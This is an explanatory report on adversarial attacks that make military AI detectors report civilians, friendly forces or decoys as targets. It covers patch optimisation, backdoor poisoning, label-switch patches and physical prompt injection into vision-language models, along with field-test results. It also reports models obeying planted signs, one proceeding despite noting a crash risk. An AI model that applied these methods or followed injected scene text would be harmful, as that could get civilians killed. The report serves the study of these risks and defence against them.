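# Attacks that make civilian objects or friendly forces look like targets to military AI

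## What does it mean to make a targeting system see a false target?

Armed forces use machine-learning models to search drone video, satellite pictures and radar images for targets. Most work on deceiving these models is about hiding from them, but an enemy can also try to make a model report a target where there is only a civilian object, a friendly vehicle or nothing at all. A false report that the enemy causes on purpose is an induced false positive. The side that owns and uses the targeting system is the deployer, and the side that tries to deceive it is the adversary.

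Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, opens *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), an essay for the Lieber Institute at West Point, with a fictional example. An occupying army, Alpha, guards a small town with AI-powered sentry guns that have never mistaken a resident for a soldier. Its opponent, Beta, prints turtle figurines with a shell pattern that makes the guns' software classify them as rifles, and smuggles them into the town. A vendor gives the turtles away one morning, and the guns kill dozens of people carrying them home from the market. Alpha withdraws every gun under public pressure, and its investigators discover what Beta did only weeks later. The fictional turtles are based on a real one, 3D-printed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that fooled an image classifier in an experiment involving no weapons. Kwik thinks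 the incident could happen with today's technology.

### What a detector reports

The software behind such a gun is a detector, a model that finds and labels objects in sensor data. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) describes a general form that covers most common designs. For each image, the model proposes a large, fixed number of rectangular boxes. Each box has a probability for every possible label (tank, lorry, bus and so on) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) says the raw output can include up to thousands of boxes per image, many of them overlapping, so a clean-up step deletes the duplicates. The system then reports only the boxes whose confidence score reaches the threshold. Because the label probabilities must add up to one,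 even an object that isn't on the list, such as a turtle, gets a label from it, and only a low confidence score keeps that object out of the report.

A false positive is a report of a target where there is either nothing or something that is not a target. A false negative is a real target that the system misses. Lowering the threshold generally reduces false negatives but increases false positives. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection in Orchard Imagery* (2026) compared several detectors at a very low threshold, 0.05, in a setting where nobody was trying to deceive them. One detector found 97% of the apples but also produced 5,061 false positives, so its precision, the share of its reports that were correct, was only 22%. Another found practically the same number of apples with 920 false positives, which shows that the number of false positives depends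 on the model as well as the threshold.

When a targeting system is set to miss fewer real targets, it may report more civilians as targets. The legal scholar Renato Wolf (2025) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*. In his example, if the deployer requires a match on every listed feature, one report in a hundred is false, but the system misses half of the real targets because they don't show every feature. If the deployer accepts a match on 90% of the features, the system catches more targets but also reports more civilians.

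The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) gives the rule that minimises expected loss: accept a detection only if the odds that it is real are at least C_FP / C_FN, where C_FP is the loss from accepting a false detection and C_FN is the loss from rejecting a true one. A deployer who considers a strike on a bus ten times worse than a missed tank should require odds of at least ten to one, or a probability of about 91%.

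Developers estimate the odds that a detection is real from test data, by counting how often detections with the same score turned out to be real. If an adversary makes a bus score 0.95, those odds no longer apply. In the journal article *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), Kwik writes that adversarial inputs, which are objects, patterns or signals that exploit a model's learned associations, produce wrong outputs, often with high confidence. A stricter threshold may not remove these false detections, because it only removes detections with low scores.

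### From sensor to strike

Several steps usually separate a detection from a strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes these steps for the software platform that Palantir supplies to US forces. Suppose a drone films a civilian lorry that an adversary wants the deployer to mistake for a missile launcher.

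The scene in front of the camera is the easiest thing for an adversary to manipulate. It can alter how the lorry looks, or add a misleading heat or radio signal, without access to the deployer's computers. A computer-vision model then labels what the camera delivers, and a yellow box appears around the lorry on a user's screen. The adversary may also have tampered with the model long before, through a poisoning attack, by slipping altered examples into the data from which the model learns. It can plant a backdoor the same way, which is a hidden response that a chosen trigger sets off later. Poisoning takes some access, but Kwik points out that an adversary can sometimes just leave tampered data on the internet and wait for careless developers to collect it. Chinese military writers also recommend pushing junk data into an opponent's pipeline, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners,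 AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025).

The lorry then becomes a nominated target. In a demonstration covered by DefenseScoop (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how a few mouse clicks create a detection and move it into a workflow. People are still responsible for validating the AI's labels, and they can check the lorry against other sources. US Central Command's version of Maven had 179 sources in 2024. An adversary who expects this check has to plant matching evidence in some of those sources or rely on reviewers to rush. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of an AI-assisted strike, the analyst has three minutes to review the evidence against a man and skips part of it.

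After approval, the user compares the available strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel. This comparison doesn't test whether the lorry is a launcher. The user then orders the strike and watches the result through surveillance feeds.

An autonomous weapon can fire without human approval. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, calls the risk direct because a false identification can lead immediately to lethal force. With a decision-support system such as Maven, harm follows only if a person acts on the false identification. Kwik's sentry guns are autonomous, so they could fire on the false identification caused by the turtles without a person acting on it first.

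### What the adversary wants from the error

Kwik sorts attacks on military AI by the adversary's goal. In a military false positive, the adversary wants the deployer to attack its own forces. A poisoned system might classify the deployer's tanks as the adversary's and fire on them, or a remote operator might approve a strike on a friendly compound because adversarial inputs distorted the picture on the screen. In a civilian false positive, the adversary wants the system to hit civilians, as Beta did with the turtles. The deaths can turn the local population and foreign opinion against the deployer, and may force it to retire weapons that otherwise work well.

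In an agnostic false positive, the adversary doesn't care what the system hits as long as it isn't the adversary's own side. Kwik imagines a swarm of armed drones that wastes its fire on barrels, trees or civilians while the adversary's column advances. He compares this to the Second World War, when the British sent Germany false intelligence reports that caused German bombs to fall on civilian neighbourhoods. Kwik presumes the purpose was to draw the bombs away from military targets, not to destroy English homes. A plan to kill civilians could have destroyed the same houses, so only the adversary's purpose separates a civilian false positive from an agnostic one. In Kwik's analysis, that purpose helps to decide who bears legal responsibility.

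The remaining two strategies do not depend on a false target. A false negative hides something real. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from UT Austin's Radionavigation Laboratory, explains that Russian military trucks at the Ukrainian front carry zebra stripes for this reason. Striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data, so a model may fail to recognise them. Researchers have also tended to focus on false negatives. For example, when RAND, the US research organisation, studied whether attacks on Pentagon AI were practicable, its scenario had an enemy forcing false negatives.

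In a random drop, the adversary aims only to make the system less accurate, perhaps until the deployer stops trusting it and switches it off, so any error is useful. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) describes a laboratory attack on radar-image detection that produced a mix of errors like this. On some images the detector's confidence fell, on others it missed the targets, and on others it raised numerous false alarms. Those false alarms are also induced false positives, but the attacker did not choose what they would be.

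Kwik reasons that the more specific the error, the harder it is to produce and the less an adversary can rely on it, so making a system waste shots on anything at all should be easier than making it shoot at friendly tanks. An adversary who wants the system to attack its owner's forces and also ignore the adversary's soldiers would perhaps need a backdoor, because without a trigger the deployer would soon notice its machines destroying one another.

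### Honest errors, hijacked weapons and disguises

Detectors also make errors that nobody intended. In Kwik's comparison, a human observer may mistake a tractor for a tank in a blizzard, while a model might cope with the snow but fail because of a random bumper sticker. The model's error is an induced false positive only if somebody put the sticker there to cause it; otherwise it is accidental. People make accidental errors too. Wolf cites NATO's bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war as a misidentification, in which the attackers mistook the embassy for a different building. Accidental and induced errors can look the same from the outside. Alpha's investigators, for example, start with what seems to be a malfunction, and only the figurines connect the dead.

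A hacker who takes over a weapon can choose its target and when it fires, so the hacker doesn't need to fool its detector. Beta did not have this control over Alpha's guns. It changed how the guns would identify anyone holding a turtle, but still needed Alpha to keep them switched on and the townspeople to walk past. A backdoor is closer to a hijacking because the adversary can choose when to show the trigger, possibly to a whole fleet that runs on the same model. The difference matters to lawyers, who ask which side was in control when the weapon fired.

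Soldiers who pass themselves off as protected persons are trying to avoid being attacked. In another of Kwik's hypothetical cases, soldiers wear sunglasses that cause an autonomous tank to label them as staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross. The label is false, but the error is a false negative because the system misses a real target. Kwik also imagines an attack that makes a system report dozens of non-existent civilians around a military compound, so that it cancels a strike because the expected civilian harm is excessive. This attack also protects a real target, since the system reports the non-existent people as civilians rather than as targets.

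### Why a dummy tank counts

Kwik's articles deal with countermeasures that exploit a weakness peculiar to machine learning, its reliance on data. Smoke blocks the line of sight that a laser-guided bomb needs, and jamming disrupts a drone's communication link. An adversarial pattern exploits the associations that a model learns from examples instead of following a rule about what a rifle is. Some of those associations are irrelevant or imperceptible to people, so the model can mistake the turtle for a rifle while a person still sees a turtle.

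A dummy tank can work without any such weakness because it has the outline of a tank, and sometimes the heat and radio emissions too, so it can deceive an analyst as well as a detector. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* says physical decoys are meant to mislead enemy analysts into assessing them as legitimate targets. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes Ukrainian dummy air-defence systems that can consist of painted wood, metal and parts from broken equipment. A team stays nearby to move the pieces around, and its visits after a strike help to persuade the Russians that they hit something real. A detector that labels such a decoy a launcher is arguably doing what its developers trained it to do.

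The dummy tank and the pattern on the turtle both exploit a detector's reliance on what Wolf calls proxy features, outward signs that usually accompany the property that matters. Enemy soldiers, for example, are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's armed forces, and the uniform is only a proxy for that membership. A camera cannot detect membership, or whether the gun on a turret works, so a detector has to rely on signs. An adversary induces a false positive by producing the sign where the property is absent. People would recognise the signs on a dummy tank, whereas only a model would respond to the pattern on the turtle as a sign of a target, but the operator receives the same report in either case.

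Chinese military planners also group these methods together. Defense One describes a doctrine that includes corrupted data, inputs crafted to confuse an algorithm, and coatings and emitters that imitate another vehicle. According to the Red commander in an exercise at the Zhurihe training grounds in the Gobi Desert, decoy guns and imitation unit signatures drew the opposing Blue force, which used AI-assisted targeting, into firing at false targets. Firing gave away the positions of Blue's guns, and Blue had lost more than half of its fire units by the time the controllers stopped the exercise.

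## How can a machine be made to see a target in an ordinary object?

Researchers use automated search to find patterns that make a model mistake one object for another. A program makes small changes to the surface of an ordinary object and keeps those that raise the model's score for a chosen label.

### One pattern for many views

Early adversarial inputs were altered image files. They often stopped working when the camera moved or the light changed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by scoring each candidate pattern under many simulated conditions. Their search looks for the altered object x′ that maximises

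E [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d( t(x′), t(x) ) ]

Here x is the ordinary object and x′ is the same object with a changed surface. The letter t stands for one set of viewing conditions, such as angle, distance and lighting, so t(x′) is the picture of the altered object that the model receives. The label the adversary wants is y, for example "rifle", and P(y | t(x′)) is the probability the model assigns to that label for that picture. E is the average over all the viewing conditions the adversary expects.

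The logarithm penalises patterns that fail badly from some directions. Suppose one pattern gets a rifle probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while another gets 0.5 from both. Both average 0.5, but the average logarithm is about −2.3 for the first and −0.7 for the second, so the search ranks the second higher.

The last part of the formula keeps the object recognisable to people. The function d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets how much that difference counts against a pattern. An adversary who doesn't care whether anyone notices the pattern can set λ to zero.

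Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of viewing conditions generally requires a more visible change to the object, and if the range is too wide, no pattern works. Their search also needs access to the model's internals to calculate which changes will raise the score. An adversary is unlikely to have that access to a military detector. Without it, the adversary would have to develop the pattern on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) calls transfer the most critical hurdle to practical physical attacks.

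### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed two objects to test their method, a baseball and the turtle that inspired Kwik's fictional figurines. They tried to fool Inception v3, a standard image classifier that assigns a label to a whole photograph and was right about 78% of the time on a common benchmark. They picked the false labels at random, "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. They then took 100 photographs of each object from different positions.

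The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in only two. It labelled the baseball espresso in 59 photographs, gave another wrong label in 31 and labelled it correctly in 10. It had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. In a larger test, the researchers altered 200 virtual objects, and the classifier gave the chosen label in 83% of views on average, although the rate was much lower for some objects.

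These results show that a pattern on a real object can produce one specific false label from many directions, but not that a sentry gun would fire at the turtle. An image classifier assigns a label to every photograph, while a detector first has to find an object in a scene and can report nothing. The researchers also had full access to the model and photographed the turtle as the main subject of each picture.

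Later researchers applied the averaging method to other kinds of model. *Tex3D* (2026) uses it for patterns on objects handled by a robot whose model turns camera images and written instructions into movements. In one set of simulated tasks, the robot failed 11.8% of the time normally, 18.8% with random noise on the object, and 81.1% with the adversarial pattern. In *Beyond the Patch* (2026), which tested attacks on robots with moving cameras, patterned three-dimensional objects worked better than flat patches as the viewpoint changed. A pattern over a whole vehicle should therefore be more dependable against a circling drone than a poster on its roof.

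### Stop signs on a cupboard

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, attacked the detector YOLO v2 instead of a classifier. YOLO v2 divides a picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes in each, for a total of 1,805. A box's score is the probability that it contains any object multiplied by the probability of its most likely label. For example, a box with a 60% probability of containing something and a 50% probability of "stop sign" scores 0.3. A blank wall has no object for the detector to mislabel, so an attacker has to raise both probabilities.

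In a test of what they called a creation attack, researchers put several copies of a printed sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet (3 metres). The object detector YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The results varied with the sticker's size, its surroundings and the camera's movement.

Eykholt and colleagues described these results as preliminary because they had spent much less time on creating false signs than on hiding real ones. They also used a threshold of 0.1 instead of the detector's default of 0.25, so the detector might not have reported some of the false signs at its default setting.

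Zhao, Zhu and colleagues extended the range to 25 metres in *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018). They made a poster that YOLO v3, a later version of the detector, detected as a stop sign, and called this an appearing attack. On a cloudy day, the poster worked in more than 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, even from 60 degrees to the side. From straight ahead, it worked in more than 80% of frames out to 25 metres. On a sunny day, reflections made it much less reliable beyond 15 metres.

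The researchers also filmed the poster from a moving car, at about 6 and 30 km/h, on a straight road and while turning at a crossroads. The detector reported a false stop sign in 63% to 81% of frames. The same method produced posters that the detector reported as a person or a traffic light, but the detailed measurements are only for the stop sign. The false person matters more for military use, because a weapon that fires at people could treat it as a target.

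Other researchers have since photographed printed patches in public places for a dataset called APRICOT. Researchers have also made lidar, a laser-based sensor, detect objects that aren't there.

### Why creating an object differs from hiding one

An attacker can make YOLO v2 detect a nonexistent stop sign by pushing just one of its 1,805 boxes above the threshold for "stop sign", whereas hiding a real one requires keeping all of them below it. The false detection must also have the right label. If people react only when the detector reports a missile launcher, making it report a lorry doesn't help the attacker.

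Creation requires only one box, but it isn't easier than hiding in every experiment. Eykholt and colleagues hid a real stop sign in about 85% of frames indoors and 64% to 73% outdoors. These rates were mostly better than those of their creation attack, although they had put more work into hiding. Zhao and colleagues found that creation works best from nearby and straight ahead, where the camera captures the pattern clearly, while hiding works better from far away and from the side.

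Zhao and colleagues also tested whether patterns made for YOLO v3 would work on other detectors. In outdoor videos, Mask R-CNN reported the false stop sign in 56% of frames, while SSD reported it in only 8%. The pattern for hiding a real sign worked on Mask R-CNN in only 9% of frames. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, which makes them hard to hide and relatively easy to fake. If this holds for military detectors, tuning a model to miss as few tanks as possible may also make false tanks easier to create.

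The gap in difficulty between hiding an object and creating a false one can grow when a system remembers what it has detected. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that commercial cars often keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed every time the system could detect it, whereas a single success is enough to create a false one.

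Suppose a car has ten chances to detect a sign, and either attack works half the time, independently at each chance. The hiding attack would succeed at all ten chances about 0.1% of the time, while the creation attack would succeed at least once about 99.9% of the time. Real video frames resemble one another, so the chances aren't independent and the gap would usually be smaller. Wang and colleagues proved that, with this kind of memory, hiding is never easier than creating, and calculated that the difference in success rates can exceed 93 percentage points. They tested only hiding on commercial cars, so the advantage for false signs comes from their mathematical model.

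Whether a targeting system has the same weakness depends on how it combines frames. A pattern that works briefly may be enough if a single detection puts a lasting marker on an operator's map, but not if the system requires the same detection in most frames. Eykholt and colleagues expected real systems to rely on a majority of frames, and the attacks in some of their videos of creation attacks would have failed that test.

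### A chosen error or any error

*On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) distinguishes targeted attacks, which optimise the model's output towards a wrong answer the attacker has chosen, from untargeted attacks, which optimise it away from the correct answer without aiming for a particular wrong one.

In the turtle experiment, the classifier gave the turtle the label the researchers intended in 82 of 100 photographs, or 98 if any wrong label counts as a success. For the baseball, the figures were 59 and 90. This supports Kwik's view that more specific errors are harder to produce, although the researchers always aimed for one label and didn't run a separate untargeted attack.

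Many of the turtle's other wrong labels were close to "rifle", most commonly "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle". Similarly, the classifier often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery" when it didn't choose "espresso". A weapon that treats every kind of gun as a threat could therefore react to more than 82% of the turtle photographs. But an arbitrary error might instead have led the classifier to label the turtle "vase", which wouldn't have made the guns in Kwik's example fire.

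In *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch*, Shapira, Bitton and colleagues (2022) tested a patch designed to make a traffic-camera detector report any car carrying it as a bus. This targeted error is closer to the military case, where an adversary might want a civilian lorry to be labelled as a missile launcher. In both cases, the detector already finds a vehicle and only the label has to change.

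The researchers printed the patch and drove two toy cars towards a camera. YOLOv5, a later YOLO model, labelled the cars as buses 95.9% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a patch of random colours. When the researchers added the patch digitally to cars in recorded traffic videos, the success rate was between 88% and 95%. With another patch, 89% of the cars were labelled as trucks.

Getting the detector to assign one particular label was difficult because the search could easily produce a different result. While the program was adjusting the patch, the detector sometimes labelled cars as a third kind of object or stopped detecting them, so the researchers had to keep following each car through these changes. When they followed only the cars that the detector still recognised as cars, the success rate in the traffic videos fell from 95% to 55%.

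Even when a patch worked, the detector sometimes labeled the toy car as both a car and a bus. This happened in 7.5% of cases, and in 33% when the patch was on the car's door. An operator who saw two labels on one vehicle might look more closely.

The patch was also much less effective on other models. The version made for YOLOv5 caused YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 to label only about 10% of cars as buses, and caused Faster R-CNN, a different type of detector, to mislabel 48%. A patch developed against all three YOLO versions together worked on 78% to 88% of cars with those versions and on 57% with Faster R-CNN, which the researchers had not used to develop it. An adversary who can guess roughly which family of models the deployer uses may therefore be able to fool the model without knowing exactly which one it is. However, the cars in the physical test were toys, and the videos lasted only three or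 four seconds.

An adversary who only wants to flood a system with targets doesn't need this precision. *TOG* (2020) describes a fabrication attack that pushes a detector away from its normal output until it reports many false objects. A related attack keeps the detector's boxes in place and changes their labels. Attackers can also prepare one fabrication pattern in advance and apply it to different pictures, according to *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020). These attacks change the digital image, so an adversary would need access to the video feed or a physical version of the attack.

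In Kwik's terms, fabricated objects could be enough to cause an agnostic false positive, but a civilian or military false positive requires the system to label the intended victim as a target.

### Backdoors that generate objects

The patterns described so far exploit associations that a model has already learned. An attacker can also add a new association during training, called a backdoor, that links a trigger to a false output.

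In *BadDet* (2022), Chan, Dong and colleagues put backdoors in two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. In their object generation attack, a small trigger anywhere in the picture made the detector report a person at that spot. They give the example of a self-driving car that brakes on a motorway for a person who isn't there. The same error in a weapon could make it detect a soldier on an empty road.

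The trigger produced a false person 95% to 98% of the time. More than 95% of the false people had confidence scores above 0.98, so a threshold strict enough to remove many of them would also remove many real detections. On pictures without the trigger, the detectors performed less than 10% worse than clean detectors, so a deployer who tested them only on such pictures might not notice anything wrong.

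Chan and colleagues also tried to hide real people from the model, but this worked only 55% to 80% of the time. They explain that the model only has to memorise what the trigger looks like to generate an object, whereas to hide a person it has to learn how the trigger should cancel the features of people who all look different. They also tested sheep, which appeared far less often than people in the training pictures. The trigger still generated sheep 99% of the time but hid real sheep only 37% of the time. Eykholt and colleagues found the reverse, that hiding was more reliable. The results probably differ because the backdoor teaches the model to recognise the trigger directly.

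Developers often download an existing model and train it further on their own data. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, this didn't remove the object-generating backdoor, and the trigger still worked 92% to 94% of the time after further training on clean pictures. Backdoors that changed the labels of real objects worked only 14% to 18% of the time after the same training. Chan and colleagues also developed a check for pictures containing a trigger, which sorted about 91% of pictures correctly for the object-generating backdoor.

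The researchers added these triggers to the pictures digitally. A real attack would need a trigger that works as a printed sign or another object in front of a camera. *BadDet+* (2026) cites work by Doan and colleagues showing that computer-made triggers like those in BadDet carry over poorly to physical objects such as traffic signs. Including photographs of physical triggers in the training data made the attack more effective. Other researchers have used everyday objects, such as a basketball, as triggers. *DETOUR* (2026) mentions an earlier physical backdoor attack that caused false positives.

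In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works on defence, tried a modified BadDet attack on pictures of military vehicles. They considered this kind of attack plausible because an adversary could attach the trigger to a tank or building without breaking into the deployer's computers. The attack worked only when they had altered a substantial part of the training data, so they questioned whether it was practical. Their vehicle dataset was small, and they called for larger military datasets to measure the risk properly.

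### Words that redirect a drone

Some newer systems use vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in words. An operator can write a sentence describing what to look for instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. These models can also read writing in the scene, and they may treat it as evidence or even as an instruction. Researchers use the term "physical prompt injection" for putting text in a scene to change the model's answer.

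In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack on CloudTrack, a drone system that first uses a detector to find objects of the right general kind, such as cars, and then uses a vision-language model to identify the one that matches the operator's description. In one test, police were looking for a Santa Cruz Police Department patrol car. Without an attack, the model rejected both cars in the scene, an unmarked police car and a black civilian sports car. When the researchers added lettering that identified the civilian car as the patrol car, the system reported that it had found the patrol car.

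The detector correctly found a car, and the error came from the vision-language model that was supposed to check the detector's result. Adding such a model to catch false detections may therefore give an adversary another way to cause them.

The researchers also tested a drone choosing a rooftop for an emergency landing and a self-driving car choosing its next action. They used two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, on pictures that the researchers hadn't used to develop the signs.

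| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a police car from the air | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Choosing a rooftop for landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Choosing a driving action | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

The signs had a large effect on GPT-4o in every task. They affected InternVL less, especially in driving, where it already gave the attacker's answer a third of the time without a sign. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable to signs in new scenes because it is better at reading text. If they are right, reading text better won't by itself protect newer models, and may make them easier to mislead.

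In a flight simulator, a drone always landed on the safer of two roofs when there was no attack. With a misleading sign on the other roof, it landed on that roof in 92% of runs. The researchers then put printed signs in front of a small robotic car whose path was blocked by another vehicle. GPT-4o generated an instruction to go ahead in 88% of cases when the sign was on the other vehicle and in 93% when it was beside it, compared with 4% without a sign. In one case, the model's output mentioned that the car might crash but still instructed it to proceed.

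The evidence for false targets is weaker than the evidence for the robotic car. The pictures for the police-car search came from a simulator, and the researchers added the lettering digitally. They also assumed that the attacker knew the system's instructions and could test signs on the same model beforehand. Both models were general-purpose, without special training for the task, and are old by the standards of late 2026.

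People can read these signs too, unlike the pattern on the turtle. Someone who sees the civilian car might ignore the lettering because the rest of the car doesn't look like a police vehicle. Burbano and colleagues also found that signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English could redirect the driving system, so an adversary could choose a language that people nearby don't understand.

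*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that this sensitivity to text is a general property of how such models learn to combine words and images, and notes that many earlier attacks depended on a particular model or question and were unreliable in varied physical conditions. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which studies models on wearable devices, assumes that the attacker knows what kind of scene the user is in but not what the user will ask. It looks for the text that works best on average over the likely questions, just as the turtle's designers averaged over viewing conditions. An adversary who expects a drone to search for military vehicles could use this approach without knowing exactly how the operator will describe them.

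## How well do these attacks work outside the laboratory?

The researchers who fooled detectors with stop-sign posters and toy cars knew which detector they were attacking and roughly where the camera would be, but an adversary in the field may know neither. The few tests under more difficult conditions have mostly produced much lower success rates.

### Sixty patches in public places

In the summer of 2019, MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, had 20 volunteers photograph printed patches in public places with their phones. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting 1,011 photographs of 60 different patches. Each patch was meant to make one of three common detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD or RetinaNet) falsely report one of ten kinds of object, such as a person, a suitcase or a cat. The patches were 10 inches (25 cm) across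 and usually filled about 2% of the picture.

The researchers ran the photographs through all three detectors with a threshold of 0.3. The first figure in each cell below is the share of photographs in which the detector reported the intended object at the patch. The second is the share in which it reported any object there.

| Patch designed for | Tested on Faster R-CNN | Tested on SSD | Tested on RetinaNet |
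|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 17% / 43% | 0% / 15% | 5% / 34% |
| SSD | 14% / 39% | 6% / 20% | 4% / 30% |
| RetinaNet | 1% / 33% | 0% / 15% | 3% / 29% |

Even against the detector it was designed to fool, a patch made the detector report the intended object in only 3% to 17% of photographs. When the researchers pasted the same patches into pictures digitally, the rates were 23% to 50%. Patch size probably explains some of the difference, because the digital patches filled 5% to 25% of the picture.

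Larger patches generally worked better. SSD detected the intended object for its own patches in 1% of photographs where the patch filled less than a tenth of the picture, 41% where it filled between a tenth and a fifth, and 67% where it filled more. The last two figures come from only 22 and 12 photographs. A lorry filmed by a high-flying drone would usually fill much less than a tenth of the frame, so the results for small patches are more relevant. Those patches worked in 15% of photographs for Faster R-CNN and 1% for each of the other detectors.

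Camera angle also mattered, at least for Faster R-CNN. It falsely detected the intended object for 21% of the patches designed to fool it when the camera faced them almost directly, 16% at angles of up to 45 degrees, and none at steeper angles, although only nine photographs were from those steeper angles.

The detectors reported some object at the patch much more often than they reported the intended one. Square patches often produced kites, televisions or books, while round ones produced frisbees or doughnuts. This suggests that the detectors were partly reacting to the shape and bright colours of the card. The researchers didn't photograph plain coloured cards for comparison, so the adversarial pattern may not have caused all of these errors.

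The patches transferred unpredictably to other detectors. Patches made for SSD worked better on Faster R-CNN than on SSD itself, while patches made for RetinaNet hardly ever produced the intended object on another detector. An adversary who doesn't know the deployer's model might therefore succeed, but couldn't rely on the attack working.

A stricter threshold would have removed other reports along with the false ones, because their confidence scores were similar. Looking for the patches themselves worked better. Braunegg and colleagues trained another detector on pictures with patches pasted into them, and it found about 98% of the patches in the real photographs. A version trained on patches of random noise found almost as many, so colour, texture and shape seem to have been enough to identify the patches. The researchers expect that an adversary who knew about such a filter could design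 patches to avoid it.

### RAND's test in the desert

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), describes a hypothetical military searching for one valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted communications. People have time to analyse only a small part of the data, so AI sorts it and people review what the AI reports. The adversary can alter physical objects and signals but not the military's computers. The researchers excluded break-ins because they reasoned that an adversary with access to those computers could do more damage in other ways.

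In this scenario, the adversary could hide the asset or use decoys to overwhelm the reviewers with false reports, perhaps until they had to ignore the AI. Zhang and colleagues studied only hiding because their time and resources were limited and their sponsor preferred it. They left false targets for future work.

For their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues attached printed patches to a Jeep in the California desert, laid others on the ground along its route, and filmed from a drone at up to 400 feet (120 metres). They had full knowledge of the three detectors they were trying to fool. Digital versions of the patches had reduced detection almost to zero, but the printed ones interfered with detection only up to about 100 feet (30 metres), because above that height the camera didn't capture the pattern clearly. They estimate that an adversary facing real surveillance aircraft would need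 patches at least the size of a football field, too large for a vehicle.

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give more detail on the test covered in the RAND report in their technical paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. Their patches tended to make a detector report a cluster of non-existent objects on the patch and sometimes miss real objects nearby. The non-existent objects appeared when the researchers added the patches digitally, even to pictures of the desert site, and when they photographed printed patches close up with a phone. In the drone video, they couldn't find a single frame in which the patches worked as intended. This finding is more negative than the RAND report's, but the two may count success differently. In the report's examples from 100 feet, the detectors reported the Jeep as two objects instead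 of one.

Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the main problem. They had designed some of the patches on satellite pictures, at the equivalent of 48 metres across, but printed them 1.2 metres across. In one digital example, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of how a patch designed for a drone's usual height would perform. The researchers did try to make one patch work at different sizes, but it did no better.

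RAND's other experiments also showed little reason for an attacker to use adversarial patterns. In a test of a program that identifies speakers by voice, adversarial noise reduced accuracy from 82% to 70%, while simply lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. In simulated radar images, small metal reflectors on vehicles cut a detector's accuracy score from 57% to 32%, but retraining the detector on such images brought it back to 56%. Reflectors scattered at random didn't change the score, which suggests that the detector didn't confidently mistake many of them for vehicles.

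Not all of these lessons apply to false targets. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if a patch hid a vehicle in 99% of frames, the detector would still find it about once every 3.3 seconds in ordinary video, often enough for good software to track it. The same calculation favors an adversary who wants to create a false target, because a pattern that worked in only 1% of frames would produce a false report just as often. Both calculations assume that errors in different frames are independent, and a system that requires repeated detections would discard most of the false reports. The need for a large, stationary patch is also less of a problem for a false target, which doesn't have to move.

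### What an adversary in the field lacks

An adversary usually doesn't have a copy of the deployer's model. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by attacking a simple classifier of everyday pictures that was normally right 73% of the time. They reduced its accuracy to 8% with complete knowledge of the model, and to 18% without knowing its design or having its training data. Keeping the model secret seems to offer little protection here, but the attack could change every pixel, and any wrong label counted as a success.

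Not having access to the model is the biggest handicap when an adversary needs a particular wrong label, as they do to create a false target. In APRICOT's digital tests, patches used on a detector they weren't designed for made it report some object at least 62% of the time, but the intended object only 1% to 37% of the time. To hide a tank, an adversary only needs the detector not to report a target, so any other label will do.

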